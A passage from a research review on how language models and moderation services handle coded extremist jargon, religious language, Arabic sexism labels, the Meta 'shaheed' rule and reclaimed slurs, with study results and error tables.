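Models do much better on some kinds of coded language. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B could define 300 terms from each of two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white-supremacist Stormfront. Experts graded the answers. Given only the term and a general explanation of in-group language, the model defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. This rose to 90.3% with full instructions and ten posts containing the term. For Stormfront, the figure with ten posts was 73.5%.

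Much of this jargon is easier to decode than a historical allusion. Users of Incels build hundreds of words from a few parts, such as *-cel* for a type of incel and *-maxx* for improving something, and the surrounding posts show how people use them. Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, which readers often can't work out from context. Even ten posts can be misleading, as with "apache", which can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts happened to be about helicopters.

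The model was also given terms already identified as jargon, whereas a moderator has to notice them first. When de Kock and colleagues asked models to decide whether a word belonged to a forum's jargon, the best F1 was 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. Full instructions raised F1 by about 10 points, a substantial gain from prompt design. Adding example posts did not consistently raise it further, because the models then labelled too many ordinary words as jargon. The large improvement in definitions came from retrieving posts for each term.

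Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* that GPT-4 recognised many coded insults against Muslims. They chose posts that contained known terms but little other abuse, and asked GPT-4 to score them from 0 (no hate) to 1 (extreme hate). The average score was 0.88. However, the test included no harmless posts, so a model that gave every post a high score would have done equally well. Several of the terms are also easy to recognise as insults because they work "mud" or "rat" into a distorted form of "Muslim".

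GPT-4 was less reliable with ordinary words. In a post that used the common name "Abdul" as an insult, it mistook the word for someone's actual name and flagged the post only because the same sentence contained an obvious slur. It gave a score of 0.1 to a sentence about "Mohammedan friends" and 0.9 to one about "mohammedan wretches". Both used the same outdated word for Muslims, so "wretches" probably made the difference. GPT-4 also had difficulty sorting hateful posts by theme, with F1 scores ranging from 0.53 for hostility to Muslim immigrants to 0.88 for insults to Muhammad. The insults to Muhammad were easier to identify because they often contained the same few words.

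Newer models can benefit from a general explanation of how coded language works. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt describing 11 ways of disguising meaning, including respelling, emoji and nicknames. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 with and without these descriptions, always including the same four labelled examples. The descriptions raised macro-F1 from 0.77–0.82 to 0.82–0.84 on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and from 0.44–0.71 to 0.57–0.81 on 800 Chinese reviews, although the researchers had not adapted the prompt to Chinese.

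This is some of the best evidence for prompt design, because the descriptions helped with codes that the prompt did not list. In English, GPT-5.4 found 76% of the posts that used indirect description, up from 65%. But many of the codes were changes to spelling or sound, which a reader can reverse without knowing any history. The models also only had to decide whether a post contained coded language. People use such codes to avoid filters when they discuss sex or self-harm, so a platform would still need to judge whether a post was hostile.

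Adding background to a post can introduce new errors. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that received an LLM-written explanation with each post. It missed 158 hateful posts, 3.6% of the test set, that it had caught without the explanations. Many were short and openly hateful, and the long, neutral explanations may have made them look like descriptions. The classifier also flagged a post about how becoming a "groyper", a member of an American far-right movement, damages a person's life. The explanation had correctly linked groypers to hateful ideas, but the post was warning people against them.

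## Error analyses of religious language

Moderation systems mistakenly flag religious devotion as harmful and allow hostility phrased as piety. In June 2023, an Instagram user in Pakistan posted a photo of herself in bridal wear with the caption "alhamdulillah" (praise be to God). Meta removed it under its rule on dangerous organisations and individuals, according to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation decisions. Meta restored the photo after the Board raised the case, and acknowledged the mistake in *Praise be to God* (2023).

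Two tweets reported in *God says we are right!* (Fawzi, Ross and Magdy, 2026) illustrate the opposite error. The tweets, from accounts linked to the United Arab Emirates, quote a supposed saying of the Prophet Muhammad that Persian is the language God hates most. They are worded as religious teaching but express contempt for Iranians. Moderation can err by treating religious words either as a warning sign, which produces false positives, or as a sign of good faith, which produces false negatives.

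### Modesty advice and sexism in Arabic

The most detailed error analysis concerns sexism. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (November 2026) presented MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They chose 68 videos on topics such as marriage, women's work and the hijab instead of searching for slurs, so sexist and harmless comments come from the same discussions. They then oversampled comments that Llama-3.1-8B flagged as likely to be sexist, so MuDAS has the same bias as the classifier-selected half of ParsHate.

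Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in it. All nine annotators were born in their dialect's country, held its nationality and still lived there. Their guidelines defined a comment as sexist if it demeaned or discriminated against women, reinforced stereotypes about them or justified harming them. The guidelines also covered "benevolent" sexism, such as the idea that a woman is a jewel a man must guard. A comment's three annotators agreed in 66% of cases, with a kappa of 0.53.

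Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two small BERT-type Arabic encoders, AraBERT and MARBERT, and compared them with GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose OpenAI model whose prompt included the annotators' definition and 24 labelled comments. The table gives results on 1,347 test comments in all three dialects. The error rates are approximations calculated from the published scores.

| | AraBERT, fine-tuned | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted |
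|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Sexist comments missed | 27% | 11% |
| Harmless comments flagged | 16% | 27% |

The difference in overall scores is barely distinguishable from chance, but the errors are very different. A platform that switched from AraBERT to GPT-5.6 Terra would miss less than half as much sexism and wrongly flag about two-thirds more harmless comments.

Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 of the comments behind these errors into categories. The table shows the main categories among the 89 harmless comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra flagged and the 73 sexist comments that only the two encoders missed.

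| Kind of comment | Majority label | Flagged only by GPT-5.6 Terra | Missed only by the encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious or modesty advice | Not sexist | 35 | – |
| Neutral debate on gender roles, money or law | Not sexist | 22 | – |
| Attack on one particular woman | Not sexist | 12 | – |
| Sexist generalisation in a longer comment | Sexist | – | 21 |
| Prescriptive or benevolent view of gender roles | Sexist | – | 20 |
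| Victim-blaming | Sexist | – | 9 |
| Policing of women's modesty | Sexist | – | 8 |

Religious advice was the largest group of false positives. In one Egyptian comment, the writer tells a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, not a choice. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled the comment sexist, but none of the three annotators did. The annotators were unanimous about 23 of the 35 comments in this group, so disagreement among them cannot explain most of these errors.

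The encoders had learned from the annotators' labels to pass such advice, but they also passed comments that the annotators considered sexist. One Saudi commenter wrote that a wife's duty is obedience and raising children. Two of the three annotators labelled this sexist, but both encoders passed it. The encoders had relatively few examples to learn from, and a comment like this contains no insult.

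The boundary between advice and policing is less clear than it appears in the table. The majority label was "not sexist" for every coded comment in the "advice" category and "sexist" for every one in the "policing" category. The one person who coded the errors may have relied partly on the annotators' labels to choose between these categories. Bazaid and Zubiaga also coded only errors, so the counts do not show how often either kind of system gets religious advice right.

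Training a model mainly for Arabic did not solve the problem. When prompted, four open Arabic-centric models (ALLaM, Fanar, Jais-2 and Atlas-Chat) flagged 27% to 52% of the comments in the combined test set that no annotator considered sexist, compared with 18% to 23% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 12% to 14% for the encoders. But the four models were much smaller than leading commercial models and may have been worse at the task for that reason. Most models also did worst on Egyptian comments, which a single score for Arabic would hide.

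### What the prompt changed

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments because it had the wrong definition of sexism. They replaced the annotators' definition with a gender-neutral one, under which a comment is sexist if it demeans or discriminates against anyone because of their gender. Without labelled examples, the model wrongly flagged about 270 comments using the neutral definition and 235 using the annotators' definition. With examples, it wrongly flagged 238 and 206, respectively. It caught 88% to 90% of the sexist comments in all four cases.

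Prompt design succeeded here, since adding the annotators' definition reduced false positives by about 13% without making the model miss noticeably more sexism. The definition specified that the annotators counted only sexism against women, which the model could not have known. The examples helped about as much again.

The annotators' definition did little to reduce false positives on religious advice, though. With the neutral definition, GPT-5.6 Terra alone flagged 115 harmless comments under both prompts, 22 of which criticised men. With the annotators' definition, it flagged 89, only one of which criticised men. Comments criticising men made up 21 of that drop of 26, while all other false positives fell only from 93 to 88.

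A more specific instruction might work better. The prompt contained the general definition but omitted the borderline cases from the annotators' guidelines and included no instructions on how to treat religious obligations. A platform could add that a call to follow a religious dress rule is permitted unless it demeans or threatens women. Bazaid and Zubiaga did not test such an instruction, so their results show only the limits of prompting with a general definition.

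English prompts gave a higher macro-F1 than Arabic ones in 34 of 40 combinations of model, test set and number of examples, by 0.04 on average. Even the Arabic-centric models usually did better with English instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, which accounted for four of the six exceptions, did about equally well with either. The overall result agrees with the earlier experiments on GPT-3.5 and on memes, but Terra's results suggest that prompt language matters less for a strong model. The comments stayed in Arabic throughout, so the result does not support translating posts.

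### Training on disagreement

Classifiers are usually trained on one label per comment, so a comment that two of three annotators called sexist counts the same as one that all three called sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared this approach with two methods that keep the annotators' disagreement.

With soft labels, the model learns the distribution of the annotators' votes. If two of three annotators called a comment sexist, the target is a probability of 0.67 instead of 1. The other method, which researchers call perspectivist, trains a separate output for each annotator on top of a shared model. The model then predicts each annotator's vote, and the majority prediction becomes the label.

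Neither method clearly changed macro-F1 in any of the 16 comparisons. To see whether the predictions came closer to the actual votes, the researchers used a distance:

distance = 2 × |actual share of "sexist" votes − predicted share|

If only two of three annotators label a comment sexist, a model that is certain it is sexist has a distance of 0.67, while one that predicts 0.75 has a distance of about 0.17. But if all three label it sexist, the 0.75 prediction does worse than certainty, with a distance of 0.5 from the correct answer.

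The soft-label models showed this trade-off. In the AraBERT model trained on all three dialects, the average distance fell by 0.21 on contested comments and rose by 0.08 on unanimous ones. Averaged over both encoders and the three separate dialects, the distance was 0.51 with ordinary labels, 0.49 with soft labels and 0.47 with an output for each annotator. These gains were small, and in most comparisons they could be due to chance.

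Knowing which comments people disagree about would be more useful for moderation, because a platform could send those to human reviewers. The best encoder ranked a random contested comment above a random unanimous one only 67% of the time, and a simple word-frequency model did so 59% to 60% of the time. One soft-label model marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested when only 25% were.

The researchers also adapted both ideas to prompts. When they asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist, its macro-F1 on the combined test set rose from 0.80 to 0.81, and its average distance fell from 0.47 to 0.40. Showing it eight of one annotator's labels and asking it to imitate that person reduced errors for the Saudi and Egyptian annotators but increased them for the Moroccans. The smaller models had trouble with the format. Fanar gave a number above three for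 958 of the 1,347 comments, though there were only three annotators.

### How consistently models recognise religious language

A model could help protect devotional posts by identifying religious language and applying a higher threshold before flagging it. *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether models can identify such language. The study had GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B label more than 880,000 sentences from the English websites of nine secular and religious environmental organisations. The sentences had no human labels, so the study can compare the models' answers but cannot measure their accuracy.

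Both models relied mostly on explicit religious words, such as references to God or scripture, but they did more than match words. A word list that the researchers compiled from handbooks on religion and ecology marked 2.4% of sentences as religious, while GPT-4o mini marked 1.2% and Llama 1.4%. The models did not mark a sentence about farmland that contained "devoted", but they did mark a line from Psalm 121 that contained none of the listed words. GPT-4o mini also marked plain descriptions, such as a mention of the apostles in prison, until the researchers instructed it not to.

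GPT-4o mini did not treat "sacred earth" or "Mother Earth" as religious, and adding the word "spiritual" to the prompt made little difference. Across the collection, the two models accepted only about a third of the sentences with "Mother Earth", a term with religious meaning in some indigenous traditions. Beijen and colleagues ask whether the models associate religion mainly with the major world religions. If so, a rule that protects religious speech would protect some communities better than others.

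The models also labelled identical text inconsistently. One passage beginning "For Our Sacred Earth" appeared 39 times in the data, and Llama labelled it religious 35 times and not religious four times. GPT-4o mini labelled it not religious every time, but labelled another repeated sentence religious in two of 12 cases. On a platform, identical prayers could therefore receive different treatment. Newer models have replaced both, and text from environmental websites is very different from posts about martyrdom or modesty, so the study is better evidence of a possible weakness than of how large that weakness is in moderation today.

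### Scripture as propaganda

Recognising scripture in a post is not enough to tell what the writer is using it for. Fawzi and colleagues studied about 124 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had suspended and linked to the governments of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt, Turkey and Iran. They asked whether these accounts used the Quran and hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) for political ends.

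One study found scripture by matching text, without an LLM. For the Quran, it searched Arabic tweets for phrases such as "God said", split the tweets at punctuation marks and checked whether any part longer than three words appeared in a verse. For hadith, it searched for "The Messenger of God said" and compared the resulting tweets with two collections, allowing for differences in wording. In samples of 100 tweets each, 95 of the supposed Quran quotations and all 100 of the hadith were genuine. Four of the five errors were the everyday phrase "In the name of God", which is also a verse.

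Precision was high, but recall was lower. Earlier work had put the hadith method's recall at about 75%. The Quran method misses very short quotations and any without an introductory phrase, so it would miss half a verse worked into an insult.

The searches produced roughly 59,000 tweets with Quran quotations and 260,000 with hadith. To find political uses, the researchers kept only those that mentioned certain countries, leaders or armed groups, which left 3,973. One researcher then read every remaining tweet and coded it as support for a country or its allies, criticism of opponents, or non-political. A second native speaker coded a random 5%, about 200 tweets, and agreement between the two was very high (kappa = 0.91).

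People who know the language and the politics can evidently make this distinction consistently, at least with a shared codebook. Keywords alone were not enough, because "Salman" may be the Saudi king or a companion of the Prophet, and many tweets mentioned a country only in passing. No model attempted the task, so the kappa of 0.91 does not show how well an LLM would do.

Opposing sides sometimes quoted the same scripture. Saudi accounts attacked Qatar with a verse about God destroying a society whose elite disobeys him, and Iranian accounts used the same verse against Saudi Arabia. Only the surrounding words and hashtags showed who the target was. Other posts required historical knowledge to understand. One predicted Iran's defeat in Iraq by quoting a hadith that there will be no Khosrow after Khosrow, a name for the ancient Persian kings.

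Most of these posts would probably not break a rule against hate speech. A verse followed by praise for a king is ordinary political speech if a citizen posts it, and Twitter had suspended the accounts because of who ran them and how they operated. Some posts went much further, such as one from an account linked to the UAE. It complained that no man in Qatar could stop a Christian journalist at Al Jazeera, whom it accused of attacking Islam, and added a verse that lists death and crucifixion as penalties. A moderator who saw only a Quran quotation would miss what could well be a threat, but flagging the verse wherever it appeared would also remove religious study.

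### The rule on "shaheed"

Meta used a fixed rule to settle the ambiguity of *shaheed*, usually translated as "martyr". Human reviewers and pre-LLM automated systems enforced the rule, so the case provides no evidence of how well an LLM understands the word.

Meta keeps a list of people and groups it considers dangerous, based partly on US government lists. It removed every post that called a listed person *shaheed* because it considered the word praise. The usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply. Meta believed the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. In 2023, after failing to agree internally on a change, it asked the Oversight Board for advice.

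The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) explains that "shaheed" can be a personal name or can honour a soldier, a victim of a terrorist attack or someone who died in an accident. Meta's rule would remove a resident's complaint about the state of a road if the road was named after someone Meta had designated as dangerous and its name included "shaheed". It would also remove a human rights defender's post calling such a person "shaheed" while condemning their execution without trial.

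Meta's rule caused these removals, rather than a failure of understanding in the usual sense. Meta knew that *shaheed* had several meanings and that "martyr" was a poor equivalent, but it wanted a rule that reviewers could apply quickly to huge numbers of posts. Even a model with perfect Arabic would have removed the complaint about the road if it had followed that rule.

The Board recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Even then, the exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation should apply. Meta had proposed six signals, including any military language, but the Board found some of them too broad.

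After the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and Israel's military response, the Board commissioned a check of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. The check shows that harmless uses are common, but it understates harmful ones because it could not include posts that Meta had already removed.

Meta tested the narrower rule on real posts from several markets. In *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024), its response to the Board, Meta reported that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content, and it agreed to adopt them in full. It declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language or region, so outsiders cannot check whether it still removes more harmless posts from Arabic speakers than from others.

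The main public evidence of the effect is a figure in Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025). After the change, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts containing *shaheed* among posts with over 50,000 views. The increase is consistent with fewer wrongful removals, but a change in the news could also have contributed, and the figure does not measure how many of the additional posts glorified violence.

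The Board's rule is short enough to fit in a prompt, and an LLM could probably consider more context than a keyword filter when applying it. The model would still need information about who is on Meta's unpublished list, and it would have to distinguish a news photo of an armed man from a tribute to him. Meta expected that judgement to be difficult at scale.

### Whose judgement counts

A religious norm can conflict with a platform's rule even when the model interprets the post correctly. Bazaid and Zubiaga could not determine whether GPT-5.6 Terra was biased against religious content or applied different gender norms than the annotators did. It may have labeled the comment about the hijab sexist only because the comment told women what they must wear.

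There is a good case for following the community. The people who labelled the comments knew how others in their country would take them, and they often agreed unanimously that religious advice was harmless. Believers also need to discuss their own obligations. A platform that applies an outside standard mainly burdens certain groups, as the Oversight Board found with Arabic speakers and Muslims. *A step in the right direction*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, welcomed the Board's opinion and called for a policy that takes more account of context.

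But a community includes the people its norms restrict. Each group of annotators in MuDAS consisted of two men and one woman, so the men could outvote her on whether a comment demeaned women. All nine annotators were between 20 and 31. In ArMIS, an earlier Arabic dataset that Bazaid and Zubiaga cite, the three annotators differed in gender and in how religious they were, and their judgements of misogyny differed systematically. A platform that defers to the majority may fail to protect the women who most need its rules, whereas a single standard is at least meant to give them the same protection everywhere.

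Whoever chooses the model can settle such disagreements without intending to. Two of the three Moroccan annotators labeled just over half of the test comments sexist, and the third labeled 35% sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra's labels matched those of the first two on 83% and 85% of comments, but matched the third's on only 73%. AraBERT's labels matched each annotator's on 75% to 76%.

The dispute over *shaheed* was more about how much risk to accept than about what the word means. A minority of the Board preferred to keep the ban or adopt a more cautious alternative. Some stressed that terrorist organisations use the word to glorify killers, which can encourage recruitment. Others thought that without good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals, Meta should err on the side of safety. CyberWell's *Meta's Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* also objected to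 the change, arguing that it weakened a safeguard against support for terrorism. The majority replied that no research had shown the word itself to cause violence, that the damage to ordinary speech was plain, and that Meta's other rules still prohibited glorification.

Fawzi and colleagues suggest that platforms work with religious scholars to set standards for handling scripture. Scholars could identify misquotations and explain how believers normally use a verse, but the results of Fawzi and colleagues' study show that the choice of scholars matters. They checked hadith tweets against collections graded by Sunni standards. Of the tweets from Saudi accounts, 77% matched a saying graded authentic. Of those from accounts in Iran, where most people are Shia, 10% did, and 77% matched nothing in the collections.

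## Error analyses of words whose meaning reverses between communities

A word can express contempt in one community and affection in another. This cultural inversion takes at least four forms, and in each, a model that judges a post by a single word will tend to misclassify it.

| Form | What the word suggests | What the writer is doing | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur reclaimed by its targets | Contempt for a group | Expressing pride or closeness | False positive |
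| Honorific or blessing used as an insult | Respect | Expressing contempt | False negative |
| Rough banter among friends | Hostility | Showing friendship | False positive |
| Hostile phrase quoted to condemn it | Hostility | Opposing it | False positive |

*Hajji* is a respectful title for a Muslim who has made the pilgrimage to Mecca, but American soldiers in Iraq used it as a contemptuous name for Iraqis.

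Models learn to rely on single words because this usually works on their training data. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that in one English dataset, 85% of sentences containing neutral words for minorities, such as "gay" or "Muslim", carried a hate label. A model that flagged all of these sentences would be right 85% of the time but would wrongly flag every harmless one. To do better, it needs to use the rest of the sentence or information about who is speaking and to whom.

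### The audit of reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang audited how moderation systems handle three reclaimed slurs: the n-word, a slur against gay men (the f-word) and "bitch" (the b-word). They took 100 labelled English posts for each slur from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. The posts were originally mostly from Twitter and an existing hate-speech dataset. Annotators from the communities concerned imagined that each post's author was also a member and said whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang counted pride and camaraderie as "reclaimed" and "neither" as "derogatory", and used the majority vote.

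The study tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B. Agreement with the majority labels (kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, the best result was 0.04, from Llama 3.1, and nearly every other system scored below zero, which is worse than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that accuracy, and only with a more detailed prompt.

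Moderation systems did not do consistently better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, but WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and had the lowest accuracy, 37%.

The scores are hard to interpret because the annotators barely agreed. On whether a slur was reclaimed, Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. One person took a tweet about women who "want a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Because agreement on the n-word was no better than chance, the majority label is close to arbitrary and no model could match it reliably. The poor results for the n-word are therefore weak evidence that models understand Black users less well than others.

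The choice of labels also affects the models' scores. Some posts used the f-word in its British sense of "cigarette". If most annotators answered "neither" for such a post, the audit counted it as derogatory, and a model that recognised it as harmless lost a point. The annotators also answered a separate question about whether the slur was derogatory, and said yes 58.5% of the time. Labels based on that question might have classed most of the posts as derogatory, which would have improved WildGuard's ranking.

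An older system, Perspective API, provides clearer evidence of unequal treatment. The annotators in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* said whether they would want each post reported if its author belonged to the community, and whether they would if its author did not. The researchers then measured the gap between the share who said yes and Perspective API's score for the same post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 for an author from the community and 0.14 for an outsider, so Perspective API in effect scored every use of the word as if an outsider had written it. For the f-word, the two gaps were almost equal, and for the b-word, the score was slightly closer to the judgement for community members.

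### How far prompts could steer the systems

In their basic prompt, Chance and Chang asked for a label without defining it. In the detailed one, they defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory", along with eight contexts such as quotation and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate). For ShieldGemma, which takes a written policy, they instead added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The F1 scores here are for detecting the "reclaimed" class.

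| System | Kind | Effect of the added text on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | Rose |
| Gemma 2 9B | General | Rose |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | Fell |
| WildLlama 7B | General | Fell |
| Omni-Moderation | Moderation | Rose |
| ShieldGemma | Moderation | Rose, from 0.45 to 0.64 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Moderation | Not steerable in this test |
| WildGuard | Moderation | Not steerable in this test |

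The gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.27, which is a lot for a change of wording. Gemma 2 corrected more labels than it made wrong for all three slurs, while most of the labels that Llama 3.1 and WildLlama changed became wrong. The Omni-Moderation result may not be independent evidence. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores, but the paper reports written explanations from it that closely resemble GPT-4o's, so a chat model probably produced them.

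The definitions may not account for all of the gains. The detailed prompt also told the general models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. The basic prompt did not, so the models' task under it differed from the annotators'. A platform usually doesn't know who the author is, and a model told to assume membership every time would fail to flag outsiders who use the slur as an insult. The detailed prompt also gave the model the role of a sociolinguist, and personas can change how strict a model is.

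The added statement mainly made ShieldGemma more lenient. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model distinguished between them to some extent. But for the n-word the two drops were nearly the same (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the probability fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). A platform that adopted this policy would wrongly remove fewer reclaimed slurs but miss more real abuse.

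The definitions also changed the models' explanations. Without them, the models described reclaimed uses of the b-word as "playful" or "affectionate". With them, the explanations for all three slurs converged on words from the prompt, such as "identity" and "camaraderie". "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the detailed prompt, became one of the most typical words in explanations of *derogatory* labels. The models seem to have repeated the definitions whichever label they assigned, although a written explanation is an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer.

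Definitions had mixed effects on the models' ability to identify the context, which a moderator needs to recognise quotation and counter-speech. Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41% and GPT-4o's from 35% to 40%, but WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight categories.

### Slurs in friendly sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested whether friendly wording cancels out a slur. They built about 1.3 million English sentences by combining 125 group names, some of them slurs, with set phrases. Most were hostile, but about 319,000 were positive, such as "All [slur] are great people", and 60,000 were neutral. Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective API. Mistral Large often refused to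 score sentences that contained slurs.

The systems disagreed sharply about slurs in positive sentences. For slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores from 0.02 to 0.14. OpenAI's service appeared to flag text at about 0.40, so it would not have flagged these sentences. The scales are not strictly comparable, because the chat models rated the sentences on request while the moderation services returned confidence scores, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

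Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as implicit hate, since the writer uses a slur while pretending to praise. That reading is fair if the writer is an outsider, but a member of the group could write the same sentence to express pride. The sentences have no author, so the test cannot show which system was right. It does show that a platform's choice of system can determine whether it removes a reclaimed slur.

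Relying on tone is also risky, because praise for the Ku Klux Klan contains no hostile words, yet a platform may well want to remove it. OpenAI's moderation service gave positive sentences about Klan members an average score of 0.03, while Mistral's gave them more than 0.99. But a system that reacts to the name alone would also flag a report about someone leaving the Klan.

### Counter-speech and quotation

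Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, using four English datasets. They then examined 928 false positives by hand, using a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a score. The first three rows of the table show shares of each service's examined false positives. The last row shows how often each service flagged harmless posts in HateXplain, one of the datasets.

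| | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 44% | 41% | 77% | 61% | 42% |

Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs may each have made up a small part of the errors because such posts were rare in the data, not because the services handled them well. Google's service had no errors with reclaimed slurs in the sample, yet it flagged 77% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. To measure the error rate for counter-speech, researchers would need to know how many counter-speech posts the services passed.

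In a separate test, Hartmann and colleagues replaced a term for a majority group with one for a minority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Using "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, so any sentence that mentions gay people, even one that defends them, starts closer to the threshold. These services are only a partial guide to LLM moderation, because Amazon's used models based on the older BERT and some of the other companies did not disclose their models.

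Chat models can make similar mistakes. *Qualitative analysis*, part of a postgraduate student project, describes a post that said someone had "collaborated with neo nazis" on a documentary. Both of the project's human readers considered the post normal, but Grok labelled it hate speech against Jews. In another post, someone taking out their own braids swore and called them "ghetto". The readers took this as a Black writer's self-deprecating joke, but Claude and Grok labelled it offensive. The project selected posts on which labels differed, so these cases don't show how common such mistakes are.

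### Swearing as a cue

Friends often swear at each other without hostility, and people swear to emphasise praise. In March 2026, Ye, Song and colleagues, in *Profanity as a cue*, a paper for a Japanese conference, tested how much swearing alone affects a model's decision. They took short English test sentences from HateCheck and changed them in three ways:

- They replaced a swear word with a blank marker, so that "The fucking train is late again" became "The [mask] train is late again".
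- They replaced it with a tag that said only that a profanity had been there.
- They added a general swear word to the end of a sentence that had none.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 12B, Llama Guard 3 and Perspective API. Masking the swear word in harmless sentences raised accuracy sharply, often to nearly 100%. Adding a swear word to harmless sentences that had none lowered accuracy sharply, and more so for the larger models. Adding one to hateful sentences made little difference to the LLMs, which had already classified most of them as hateful. Llama Guard 3 was the least affected overall, possibly because it was trained for moderation.

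Asking the models to reason before answering helped the larger ones ignore an added swear word but often made the smaller ones worse. The first step in the reasoning prompt was to check for profanity, which may have drawn attention to the swear word.

Accuracy on hateful sentences fell for every model after masking, but this result is harder to interpret because removing an offensive word can also remove the hate, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a swear word can also change a sentence's meaning. "Muslims have moved in next door" is neutral, but many people would take it as hostile if "Fuck" came after it.

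### Evidence beyond English

The audit of reclaimed slurs, the constructed sentences, the audit of commercial services and the changes to swear words all used only English. The main evidence on reclaimed slurs in other languages comes from a competition in Italian, Spanish and English, which Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues organised and describe in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (2026). They knew of only one earlier study of the subject outside English.

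The organisers collected 4,983 posts containing terms related to LGBTQ+ people, and five native speakers labelled each post. Nineteen teams then built systems to find the reclaimed uses, with 60% of the posts available for training. The table gives alpha for the annotators and macro-F1 for the systems, whose only input was the posts.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator agreement | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
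| Organisers' fine-tuned model | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| System using Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Best system | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The systems did best in Italian, where the annotators agreed most and the word itself was often a reliable cue. *Frocio* is a slur for a gay man, and respellings of it such as *forcio* appeared only in reclaimed posts. Of the 456 test posts with "trans", 451 were not reclaimed. A model could therefore score well by learning which spellings the community uses. The organisers had also searched for words such as "pride" and "rainbow", so the collection favours reclaimed uses that are easy to recognise.

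The system that used Claude ranked first in English but near the bottom in Italian. It received information about reclaimed terms, so these results do not measure what the model could do with a fixed prompt alone.

In a second round, the teams could use the authors' biographies for the Italian and Spanish posts. More than half of the systems that entered both rounds did worse with the biographies, and the largest improvement was about 0.03, even though the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on the speaker. Many biographies contained only phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid", which gave the systems no relevant information about the speaker.

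Ye and colleagues also tested their models on posts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans, without changing any words. The table shows average accuracy without labelled examples, and its last row shows how often two annotators agreed.

| | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, with profanity | Hateful, no profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 92% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97% | 77% | 58% |
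| Qwen 3 8B | 98% | 88% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 97% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97% | 83% | 77% |
| Annotators | 96% | 86% | 92% |

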